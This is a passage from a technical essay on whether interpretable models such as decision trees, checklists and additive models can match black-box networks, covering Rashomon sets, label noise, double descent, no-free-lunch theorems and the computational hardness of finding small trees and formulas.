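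The third step matters most to the dispute. If the simpler class has the lower cross-validated error, it has already outperformed the larger class on those data, and the Rashomon ratio only helps the analyst simplify further. But this advantage depends on the amount of data as well as the noise. With a hundred times as many patients and the other quantities unchanged, the square-root term shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the analyst may then do better with the larger class.

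### What noise does to the gap between models

The same group also tested the effect of noise when the size of the model class stays fixed. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and counted all the good decision trees of depth four. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose with the noise.

Uniform label noise can enlarge the true Rashomon set, because flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies the difference between any two models' risks by 1 − 2ρ. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a checklist that was two points worse than a network is only 1.2 points worse. A margin of 1.5 points would exclude the checklist from the set before the flips and include it afterwards. The network is still better, however, and with enough data training could find it.

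Noise also doesn't close the gap when the simple class can't represent the pattern. Suppose chance reverses the outcome for 20 percent of patients in the parity example. The best possible model then has a risk of 20 percent, while a tree with 1,000 leaves and 20 inputs has a risk of almost 50 percent.

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), work out how much simplification to expect. They consider methods that minimize error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity C, such as each leaf of a tree. With noisy labels, the method minimizes, on average over the flips,

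ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(h) + λC(h).

The constant ρ makes no difference to which model is best. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ gives

R(h) + [λ / (1 − 2ρ)] C(h),

so training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on cleaner ones with a heavier penalty. If λ is one percentage point per leaf, an extra leaf must normally remove at least one mistake per hundred cases. With 20 percent of labels flipped, it must remove 1.67 as measured on the cleaner labels.

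A second theorem in the paper shows that the best penalized model under noise is either as complex and as accurate as before, or simpler and less accurate on the cleaner labels. So noise gives the learner a reason to choose a simpler model, but the theorem doesn't imply that the simpler model captures the underlying pattern equally well.

The experiments used eight recidivism and credit data sets, on which Boner and colleagues report that trees with only four to ten leaves reach black-box accuracy. When up to 30 percent of the labels were flipped, the best trees shrank about as the formula predicts, but their accuracy on new cases with unflipped labels stayed very stable. The lost leaves had apparently contributed little to predicting new cases. However, the exact formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, and real noise may be heavier for some groups of patients than for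 others.

### Images, language and the next word

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, meaning those with label noise. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she contrasts these with image recognition, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She also considers language non-noisy, and this is how she explains why complex networks dominate both fields. She adds that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in these fields.

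Rudin and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a problem with a very small Rashomon set, for instance by using a complicated function to produce labels without noise. A black box's outputs are labels of this kind, so they also expect a trade-off when someone tries to imitate a black box with a simple model. But a lack of noise doesn't always make a problem hard. They say that almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. However, on a different set of handwritten digits, used by Breiman, a single tree made nearly three times as many mistakes as a forest.

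Language fits this division poorly. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, which is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition. After "The patient was", a text might continue with "discharged", "readmitted" or "a". "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, estimates that even an ideal model of the training text would be left with 1.69 natural-log units of uncertainty per fragment, equivalent to choosing among between five and six equally likely fragments. Despite this noise, large networks are much better at the task than any interpretable model so far.

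One could reply that people mostly judge language systems on tasks with a definite answer, such as whether a review is positive. Rudin may have such tasks in mind, but they don't explain why complexity helps with next-word prediction. Crook and colleagues attribute the benefit to hidden patterns in language. On this view, the next word is partly random, but its probabilities depend on the preceding text in a complicated way. Language models also train on enormous amounts of text, which reduces the estimation error that would otherwise favor a simpler class.

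The effect of noise therefore depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the underlying pattern, so it can be very different for a hospital with a few thousand patients and a dozen meaningful inputs than for a company training on much of the internet. The mathematics also differs, because the main noise theorems concern the number of right and wrong answers, while language models are scored on the probabilities they assign. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how to extend their results to other classification losses.

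Some claims made for the noise argument are too strong. Rudin and colleagues write that knowing noise is present is enough to determine whether a large Rashomon set will exist. They are writing mainly about tabular data, but noisy parity is a counterexample even there if the class consists of small trees. Rudin claims in a 2025 essay that complex networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". She is more careful in her abstract for a 2024 talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, where she writes that added complexity cannot work "in many cases". The theorems support the weaker claim that added complexity may bring little or no benefit when data are limited.

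### The critique by Crook, Schlüter and Speith

Crook and colleagues made three objections to the Rashomon argument in 2023, directed mainly at Rudin's earlier paper against black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

They point out that the argument depends on two assumptions, that Rashomon sets are large and that large Rashomon sets contain simple models, and they say nobody has argued rigorously for either. This criticism is too harsh on the second assumption, because the covering theorem proves that simple models exist under stated conditions. But those conditions may not hold for a given task, so the objection still applies to any claim about every domain. The noise papers partly answer the doubt about the first assumption by giving a reason to expect large Rashomon sets on noisy tabular data, but they give no such reason for images.

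Crook and colleagues also object that a decision tree doesn't remain understandable if it can grow without limit. Rudin's index-card standard avoids this problem, but it makes the covering condition harder to meet. There are fewer trees with at most ten leaves than with at most a thousand, so a good complex model is more likely to have no simple model nearby. A defender therefore has to show that a good approximation exists among trees small enough for people to read.

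Their last objection is that a proof that a simple model exists doesn't help anyone find it, since even finding the best decision tree is computationally hard in general. Rudin and colleagues describe newer programs that can list all the good sparse trees in minutes for most reasonably sized problems. This answers the objection for those problems, but not for an image classifier if nobody has yet defined a class of readable models worth searching.

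## What theory proves about trained models

The Rashomon theorems concern which models a class contains, not which model training produces. No theorem shows that training with a more powerful class always produces a better model, and none could, because the smaller class produces the better model in some problems simple enough to work out exactly. Learning theory shows that the outcome depends mainly on the amount of data, the noise, and how much accuracy is lost by restricting the class.

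### When a restriction hurts and when it helps

Dziugaite and colleagues show that restricting the full class H to its interpretable subset H_I lowers the risk only if it reduces the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error.

To limit the estimation error, they use the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's training error and its risk. Suppose no model in H has a gap above two percentage points. The best-fitting model may be up to two points worse than it looks, and the lowest-risk model may look up to two points worse than it is. The best-fitting model's risk is then at most four points above the lowest in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap in H is at most a constant times

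√[(VC dimension of H + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training cases.

If there are far more cases than the VC dimension of H, the estimation error is small in both classes, so restricting the choice to interpretable models can reduce it only slightly. The restriction hurts if the best interpretable model is clearly worse than the best model in H, and it makes almost no difference if the two are about equally good. With fewer cases, the restriction may reduce the estimation error enough to help.

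The closest thing to a theorem in favor of the larger class applies when data are plentiful. If the VC dimension of H is finite, the risk of the best-fitting model approaches the lowest risk in H as the data grow. So if the best model in H beats the best interpretable one by any fixed amount, then with enough cases the model trained on H will almost certainly be better. But collecting enough cases may be impractical. For a VC dimension of one million and a margin of two percentage points, the bound on the number needed is about 2.5 billion, ignoring constants. This bound is pessimistic because it must hold for every possible source of data, but the argument provides no other guarantee.

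A smaller class doesn't always have the smaller estimation error, either. If a class of capacity C contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/n, where n is the number of training cases. Without such a model, the usual limit on the error shrinks only in proportion to √(C/n). With 10,000 cases, and again leaving out constants, the limit is 4 percentage points for a class of capacity 400 that contains a nearly perfect model and 10 points for a class of capacity 100 that doesn't contain one. Label noise rules out nearly perfect models, so the larger class can have this advantage only on problems with little noise.

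The analysis assumes that people decide which models count as interpretable without looking at the training sample. It covers a hospital that decides in advance to accept any tree with at most ten leaves, but not one that trains a network, checks its predictions on the training records, and then calls it interpretable because the predictions seem sensible. Dziugaite and colleagues leave the case in which H_I depends on the training sample as an open problem.

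### An example in linear regression

Suppose a hospital predicts a recovery score from up to 50 measurements. The measurements are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and the score is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 1. The large model uses all 50 measurements. The small model uses five, chosen in advance, and misses the signal in the other 45, which has a variance of 0.1.

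For this setting there is an exact formula. Breiman, who later wrote the essay on the two cultures, derived it with David Freedman, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, extended it to models with more inputs than training cases. If a model uses p inputs and n is at least p + 2, its expected squared error on a new case is

(v + σ²) · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)),

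where σ² is the variance of the noise and v is the variance of the signal in the inputs that the model leaves out. Because the inputs are independent, the missed signal acts like additional noise. The second factor is the cost of estimating p weights from n cases.

No model can get below the noise variance of 1. The excess over that minimum is

- large model: 50/(n − 51)
- small model: 0.1 + 5.5/(n − 6)

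| Training cases | Excess error, 50 inputs | Excess error, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.020 | 0.159 |
| 200 | 0.336 | 0.128 |
| 501 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.103 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 |

The small model performs better with 200 cases, and the large one performs better with 2,000. The two classes are the same in both rows, so their sizes can't determine which model does better.

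The two models tie at exactly

n = 51 + 45σ²/v.

If v, the variance of the missed signal, were only 0.01, the large model would need more than 4,551 cases to outperform the small one. If v stays at 0.1 and the noise variance doubles, the two models tie at 951 cases instead of 501. In this simple version of the argument that noise favors simple models, noise only increases the number of cases the large model needs. If v is zero, however, the small model is better at every sample size, because the best models in the two classes are equally good and the large model has added error from estimating 45 weights it doesn't need. The covering condition of Semenova and colleagues is an attempt to identify when v is small.

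Even where the large model has lower error, the difference may be modest. With 2,000 cases, its total squared error is 1.026, about 7 percent lower than the other model's 1.103.

The small model's formula also depends on the inputs being chosen in advance. If analysts instead try every set of five measurements and keep the one that fits best, they choose among 2,118,760 sets, and some will fit well by luck. Analysts can still fix the restriction "any five inputs" in advance, but the resulting class has larger capacity and estimation error.

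### Smooth functions of many inputs

A similar comparison is possible between GAMs and models that can represent any smooth function. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, worked out how fast the error can fall when an analyst assumes only that the true function is smooth. If the function has p derivatives and d inputs, the best possible squared error falls in proportion to

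n^(−2p/(2p + d)).

The rate applies to the hardest functions of that smoothness, and no method, neural network or otherwise, can beat it on all of them.

For a function with two derivatives and one input, the squared error falls as n^(−4/5), so reducing it to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data. With ten inputs the error falls as n^(−2/7), and the same reduction takes about 3,160 times as much data, and with 20 inputs, a million times as much. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

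An additive model can avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (Stone, 1985) shows that an additive model's estimated curves can converge at the same rate as a model with one input, no matter how many inputs there are. If the true function isn't additive, the estimate approaches the closest additive function at that rate, but the difference between that function and the truth remains however much data there is. The additive model's error therefore has a fixed part, which is zero if the true function is additive, and a part that shrinks quickly as data increases. An unrestricted model's error can go to zero but may do so slowly.

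Rates leave out constants, which also matter. If both constants were 1 and the fixed part were 0.05, the unrestricted model with ten inputs would overtake the GAM at about 35,000 cases. If the fixed part were 0.01, this would take about ten million. Many real functions are easier to learn than the hardest smooth ones. For example, networks can do much better on the functions in Barron's theorem, which don't oscillate too rapidly. So the slow rate doesn't predict how a network will do on a particular table of patient records, but it does show that a model that can represent more functions needs more data when nobody knows which of them to expect.

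### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show what happens when a learner knows nothing in advance about the function it has to learn. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes/no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. There are four ways to label the other two, and whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last.

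If all 2^8 = 256 possible functions count equally, every learner has an average error of one half on unseen cases, whether it is a checklist, a neural network or a coin flip.

Some methods can still be better than others in practice. Giving every function the same weight is equivalent to deciding each unseen label by a fair coin toss, independently of everything the learner has observed, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe as assuming that learning is impossible. Real tasks are very different. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tables and images and used the predictions to compress the labels into far fewer bits, which is almost never possible when labels are random.

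Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove another version of the theorem without averaging over functions. For every learner with limited data, there is a task on which it will probably do badly although some other learner does perfectly. A method that trains large networks is a learner too, so it can't be the best on every task. Any proof of the trained-model claim must therefore assume something about the task. But the theorem doesn't favor interpretable models either, since the learner that succeeds may always output the same unreadable function.

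Wolpert's later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses a method's performance in terms of how well the method matches the functions that actually occur. A large class makes a match possible, but the learner also has to favor the right functions within it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a model class as input along with the data. Theory can guarantee that such a method will do nearly as well as the best model in the chosen class, which justifies the method but doesn't show which class to choose.

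### Networks that fit random labels

Large networks often do well with far fewer training cases than they have weights, although all of this might suggest that they would need an enormous amount of data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this problem for classical theory in 2017. They replaced the training labels in a standard set of images with random ones and found that common networks could still fit them almost perfectly. The same networks also fit the correct labels almost perfectly, but then they made few mistakes on new images. Switching off the usual safeguards against overfitting made the results only slightly worse.

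A class that can fit random labels has too much capacity for the classical bounds to give a useful limit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that such a class can still succeed on a particular task without contradicting the bounds, because a class needs finite capacity only to have a guarantee that covers every possible task.

The bounds are even less informative when labels are noisy. Suppose label noise sets a minimum risk of 11.5 percent and a network makes no mistakes on its training records. Its generalization gap is then at least 11.5 points, so no valid upper bound on the gap can approach zero, however many training records there are.

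These results undermine the argument that a larger class must have a larger estimation error. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the larger class has a smaller total error than an interpretable one.

### Double descent

Classical theory leads people to expect a U-shaped curve, in which the error on new cases first falls as a model gains capacity and then rises as it overfits. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the error often falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. They called this double descent and observed it in neural networks and ensembles of trees. Physicists had found similar curves three decades earlier.

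Linear regression is again simple enough to show how it works. Suppose there are 40 training cases and 100 inputs, the whole signal has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.04. If a model has more weights than cases, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. The table applies the formulas of Belkin and colleagues to a problem in which a few inputs matter much more than the rest. (The variance that input j contributes is proportional to 1/j².)

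| Inputs used | Squared error, inputs chosen at random | Squared error, most useful inputs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With 40 inputs and 40 cases, only one setting of the weights fits exactly, and those weights may have to be enormous to reproduce the noise. With 100 inputs, many settings fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights is much less erratic.

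When the inputs are added in random order, the largest model has the lowest error, so the larger class delivers a better trained model even though that model fits the noise perfectly. But if someone knows which inputs matter most, a model using the top five has about a quarter of the full model's error, and one using the top 14 has less than a fifth. Belkin and colleagues associate the random order with problems that have many weak inputs, and contrast these with scientific problems in which people design or select the inputs carefully. Single pixels are weak inputs, while a patient's age and earlier admissions may not be.

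The second descent also depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.04, the model with all 100 inputs would have a squared error of 2.28, which is worse than the 2.00 from ignoring the inputs.

### The preference of training for simple solutions

In the regression example, the method produces small weights by design. Ordinary training can do the same without being designed to, an effect called implicit regularization or implicit bias. Gradient descent updates a linear model's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain a linear combination of those inputs. The only exact fit of this form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

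Many researchers suspect that something similar happens in deep networks. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) says double descent is believed to result from such a bias. However, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that the proofs largely cover restricted settings and don't extend directly to deep nonlinear networks. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), it is also an open problem to determine when fitting noise does harm in settings beyond least squares.

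Belkin has used this preference to explain why a larger class might be better. If one class contains another, the larger class's smoothest exact fit to the training data is at least as smooth as the smaller class's. This is the nesting inequality with roughness in place of risk. So if training finds the smoothest fit, enlarging the class cannot make the trained model rougher. Concluding that the model will also predict better requires assuming that smoother functions are closer to the truth on that task.

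### A preference instead of a restriction

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that learners shouldn't restrict the model class at all. He recommends a very flexible class with a soft inductive bias, his term for a preference for some models that doesn't exclude the others. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power and a penalty that grows with the power. On three simple one-input problems, it did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every sample size he tried.

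In the hospital's regression problem, suppose we keep all 50 inputs but add a penalty on the squares of the 45 weights that the small model leaves out. With 200 cases and a suitable penalty, the excess error is about 0.10, compared with 0.128 for the small model and 0.336 for the large model without a penalty. With 2,000 cases it is about 0.021, again the lowest of the three. Because an infinite penalty would reproduce the small model, the larger class with the best possible penalty never does worse than the small model.

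This is probably the best theoretical argument for the larger class, but it has two weaknesses. The penalty works because someone already knew which five inputs to exempt and roughly how much signal the others carried. In practice an analyst has to estimate the penalty's strength from data, which adds some error. The gain may also be too small to matter. With 200 cases, total squared error falls by less than 3 percent, from 1.128 to about 1.10, and the reader has 45 more weights to interpret.

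Wilson also relies on an old theorem that limits the risk of each model separately. Before seeing the data, one gives every model h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. If the loss on a case is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The size of the class doesn't appear in this bound. A huge network can have a good guarantee if it has a high weight, for instance because it compresses to a small file after training. Wilson cites a network with millions of adjustable numbers whose error on a standard image test is guaranteed by this method to be at most 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. He reports evidence that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones.

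The same bound is tighter for short rules. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, δ = 1 percent, and the 59,049 rules of the form "A and not B" share the weight equally. Then each rule's risk is at most 2.8 percentage points above its training error. For a network that takes 1,000 bits to describe, with a weight of 2^−1000, the limit is about 19 points. The network would need a training error about 16 points lower to get an equally good guarantee. These are upper limits, so the rule won't necessarily predict better than the network, but the bound gives no general reason to prefer networks to checklists.

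### Choosing a network at random

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask how well a large network would predict if its training had no preference for simple solutions. They imagine picking the weights at random from all settings that fit the training data. This can't be done for a large network, but it separates the effect of the network's structure from that of the training method.

They assume that a small network with w units per layer and d layers can reproduce the true function almost exactly. The large network has W units per layer and D layers. The probability that the randomly chosen network is wrong on a new case, beyond a small tolerance, is then at most about

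wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one in a great many ways, because most of its other weights can vary without affecting the output. Settings that predict well therefore take up far more room than settings that merely happen to fit the training data.

If the small network has 10 units in each of 3 layers and the large one has 1,000 units in each of 10 layers, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. Counting weights therefore greatly exaggerates how much data the large network needs. But someone who already knew that a small network was enough could use one with 11 units in each of 3 layers, which would reduce the numerator to 990. Madhow and Wang describe the penalty for choosing too large a network as "relatively mild". Their theorem limits how much worse the larger class can do, but it is no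 reason to expect that class to do better.

The result for corrupted labels is much weaker. If a fixed share ε of the training labels is wrong, the limit is roughly Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, this is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, so it would not help with noisy hospital outcomes. The smallest network that explains the data may also not be readable, because even thirty units that all interact can be too many for a doctor to follow.

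### Whether simpler means more accurate

Sterkenburg and colleagues think these explanations of deep learning are incomplete. Classical theory proves that a low-capacity model class has a small generalization gap, whatever the task. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of a single trained model, measured by its weights, its smoothness or the length of its description. The researchers know of no theorem that links any of these properties to good prediction without an assumption about the task.

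Wilson could answer that his bound is such a theorem, since it applies to a single model and holds for every task. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound depends on the weights assigned to models in advance. It is useful only if some model with a high weight also fits the data, which depends on the task. Both points are correct. The bound can certify a network after it has been trained and compressed, but nobody can use it beforehand to prove that training will find a network with a short description and a low error.

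Goldblum and colleagues try to close the gap with evidence that real data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity. They converted tables of data on airline delays and other subjects into images and found that image-recognition networks still predicted well. This supports using large networks on many kinds of task. But the shared preference is an empirical observation about the tasks people have collected, and it also applies to other simple models. If the true pattern in a table has a short description, a small tree or a GAM may capture it too.

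A model's simplicity also depends on how it is described. Parity, for example, is easy to state in words but needs an enormous decision tree and is very hard to learn by gradient descent. A training method's bias toward simple solutions helps only when the task has a good solution that is simple by the same measure. Whether this holds for a large network needs to be tested by comparing the network with the best available interpretable model on held-out data.

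## Whether an accurate interpretable model can be found

Even if a good interpretable model exists, a comparison is fair only after someone has found it. For some interpretable classes, the search is provably hard, even though a larger class containing the same models is easy to search.

### A readable formula that is hard to find

The clearest proof concerns formulas that join three AND rules with ORs. For example, a hospital might predict that a patient will come back if

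(lives alone AND no follow-up) OR (over 80 AND diabetic) OR (earlier admission).

A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula predicts "yes" when every condition in at least one of three lists is met. A nurse could apply it in seconds. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a textbook result that finding such a formula can be impractical, even when one exists that predicts every outcome correctly from n yes/no facts. Unless RP = NP, no algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

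NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. RP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast program can solve using random choices. As *an un pac learnable problem* (2014) explains, such a program never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and it answers no at most half the time when the correct answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are different.

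The proof turns a map-coloring puzzle into invented patient records. The puzzle is whether three colors are enough to color a set of points, some of them joined by lines, so that no line joins two points of the same color. Each point has its own yes/no fact. For each point, there is a patient who comes back and whose facts are all yes except that point's. For each line, there is a patient who does not come back and whose facts are all yes except those of the two points it joins.

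If a three-term formula fits all these records, each returning patient satisfies at least one term, and that term can serve as the color of the patient's point. Two joined points can't share a term, because a term that is true of both patients can't mention either point's fact, so it would also be true of the patient invented for the line, who did not come back. A fast method for finding three-term formulas would therefore solve the coloring puzzle, which is among the hardest problems in NP.

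Allowing a somewhat longer formula doesn't make the problem easy. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) reports that the problem is hard even when the true formula has only two terms and the answer may have ten, or any other fixed number.

### The same formula in a larger class

The hospital's formula can also take the form of an AND of ORs:

- (lives alone OR over 80 OR earlier admission)
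- AND (lives alone OR diabetic OR earlier admission)
- AND (no follow-up OR over 80 OR earlier admission)
- AND (no follow-up OR diabetic OR earlier admission)

Each line takes one condition from each of the three terms. A patient who lives alone and has no follow-up satisfies all four lines, because every line contains one of those conditions. A patient who lives alone and is over 80, but meets none of the other conditions, fails both the last line and the original formula.

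With n facts there are 2n possible conditions, since a rule can require a yes or a no for each fact, so there are (2n)^3 ways to pick three conditions. For 20 facts, that is 64,000. If we treat each triple as a new yes/no input that is true when at least one of its conditions holds, every three-term formula becomes a single AND of these inputs.

A single AND is easy to find. The search starts with all 64,000 inputs and deletes every input that is false for any patient who came back. The inputs in the true formula survive because they are true for every returning patient. The remaining AND is at least as strict as the true formula, so it correctly rejects everyone who did not come back. With 10,000 patients, this takes at most 640 million simple checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a mirror image of this search, which deletes rules that negative cases contradict, and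 points out that such a search only deletes.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls a method "proper" if it always outputs a model from the same class as the true function. Proper learning is intractable here, while non-proper learning is fast.

The larger class needs more data. Dziugaite and colleagues give bounds that grow with n for three-term formulas and with n³ for the larger class. Removing duplicates and triples that are always true leaves 9,920 of the 64,000 inputs. To guarantee a risk of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, the standard bound then requires about 1,400 patients for the smaller class and about 138,000 for the larger one. The formula learned from the larger class is also harder to read, because the final AND may keep thousands of triples when the true formula mentions only five conditions.

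Moving to a larger class doesn't always make the search easy. The deletion method requires labels without noise, because a single patient who returns by chance can make it delete part of the true formula. If chance flips every label with the same probability, other efficient methods still work. But *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) shows that if outcomes may depart from the best AND rule in any pattern, it is hard to do about as well as that rule, whatever class the answer comes from. The same is true without noise for formulas whose number of terms grows faster than the logarithm of n. Both results depend on the assumption that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard.

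### Greedy and optimal decision trees

Finding the best small decision tree is also hard in general. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) proves, under a standard assumption, that no polynomial-time method can always learn an accurate tree when the true function is itself a decision tree.

CART avoids the problem by searching greedily, but it can miss an accurate tree. At each branch, it picks the single question that leaves the two resulting groups most uniform. Suppose patients come back when the answer to exactly one of two questions is yes, and otherwise don't. If all four combinations of answers are equally common, splitting on either question alone leaves two groups in which half the patients return, so CART has no basis for picking either. A search that considers both questions together finds the perfect tree.

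*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, a program that searches for the tree with the lowest score, meaning its training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. The program doesn't have to build every tree, because it can prove that whole families of them score too high to be the best.

For example, let λ be one percentage point, and suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and a training error of 10 percent, which gives a score of 15. The program then considers a partly built tree with six leaves. Some of these leaves won't be split any further, and they already misclassify 9 percent of all patients. Splitting the others can't correct these mistakes and only adds leaves, so every tree that begins this way scores at least 15. The program can discard them all at once.

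Identical records provide another bound. If ten patients have the same recorded facts and three of them came back, every tree makes at least three mistakes on them.

GOSDT also reuses its work. Asking about age and then diabetes leads to the same group of patients as asking about diabetes and then age, so the program stores the best way to divide that group and looks it up the next time. For each group, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best possible score. Once the two limits for the whole data set meet, the program has proved that no tree scores better on the training data. If someone stops the program early, it reports the remaining gap between the limits.

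*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gain from optimal search with Monk 2, an artificial data set with 432 test cases. CART's tree has 16 leaves and gets 69.4 percent of the cases right, while GOSDT's has nine leaves and gets 73.2 percent right. Neither result is impressive, since always predicting the more common answer gets 67.1 percent right. The true rule is that exactly two of six attributes take their first value. People can read that rule easily, but small trees represent counts as badly as they represent parity, so even the best tree an optimal search can find may be a poor model.

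### Testing Rudin's charge against Breiman

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin says that Breiman confused CART with decision trees in general, and that there is "a world of difference" between a CART tree and an optimized one.

She is right that the two methods differ, but the measured difference in accuracy is modest. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared them on 109 real data sets, using STreeD, a newer optimal search program. When both methods were limited to the same depth, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART did very slightly better than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. Earlier studies had contradicted one another largely because some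 limited CART's depth and others did not.

On Breiman's ten data sets, the forest's error was on average about five percentage points below the single tree's. If optimal search improved accuracy there as much as it did on van der Linden and colleagues' 109 data sets, it would close about a third of that gap at best. The comparison is rough, because the 109 data sets were two-class problems with at most 50 inputs, while some of Breiman's had more classes or more inputs. Still, it suggests that greedy search explains only part of the forest's advantage.

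The main benefit of optimal search is smaller trees. On an electricity price data set with 10,000 training cases, van der Linden and colleagues found that an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. With more data, CART without a depth limit became more accurate than the optimal trees on their largest data sets, but its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. So optimal search improves the readability of trees, which Breiman had already graded A+, more than their accuracy.

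Some critics expected exhaustive search to overfit. Van der Linden and colleagues found that it did on small samples when they didn't tune the tree's size. When they chose the size by cross-validation, the optimal trees overfitted less than CART's.

### How long the search takes

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best programs could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no inputs in about ten minutes. The number of inputs is the main obstacle, because each one adds a possible question at every branch. A numerical input such as age becomes many yes/no inputs, one for each possible cutoff.

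STreeD is much faster on many problems. In tests on synthetic data, van der Linden and colleagues found the best tree of depth four for a million cases and 50 inputs in minutes. With 300 inputs and 100,000 cases, the same search took more than two hours.

Other programs save time by not proving that their tree is the best. SPLIT, the method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), searches the upper levels of the tree thoroughly and relies on greedy trees below them. On a bike-rental data set, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar penalized error on test data. A simplified version of SPLIT usually took about one second.

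### Using a large model to find a small one

A black box can also speed up the search for a readable model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) trains a boosted ensemble and uses it to guide GOSDT. For instance, the program can assume that a small tree will also misclassify the cases the ensemble misclassifies. This raises the lower bounds, so the program can discard more trees early. If the assumption is false, the program may discard the best tree too.

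Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik wrote a program called TREPAN that extracted decision trees from neural networks. A tree trained only on real data has few examples left at its lower branches, but a network can label as many artificial examples as the tree needs.

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, 2017) compares two ways of training a decision tree to classify the MNIST digits. The tree got 94.5 percent of test images right when trained on the labels and 96.8 percent when trained on the predictions of a neural network, which itself reached 99.2 percent. The model class therefore contained a more accurate tree than training on the labels had found. These trees are harder to read than most decision trees, however, because every branch weighs all the pixels of the image.

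Rudin and colleagues expect that training an interpretable model to imitate a more complex one will reduce accuracy, so they prefer to choose directly among the good models in the Rashomon set. Frosst and Hinton's tree, which was trained to imitate a neural network, was less accurate than the network but more accurate than the tree they trained without it.

### Small networks inside large ones

Researchers have been pruning trained networks, or removing their unneeded weights, since at least 1990. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues cut a well-known image network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. This raised the question of why nobody trained the smaller network from the start.

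Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed an answer in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again, repeating the cycle several times. On small image tasks, the remaining networks often had less than a fifth of the original weights and learned as well as the full network. With new random starting values, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin compared the successful combinations of connections and starting values to winning lottery tickets. In their proposal, a large network is more likely to contain one because it has more combinations.

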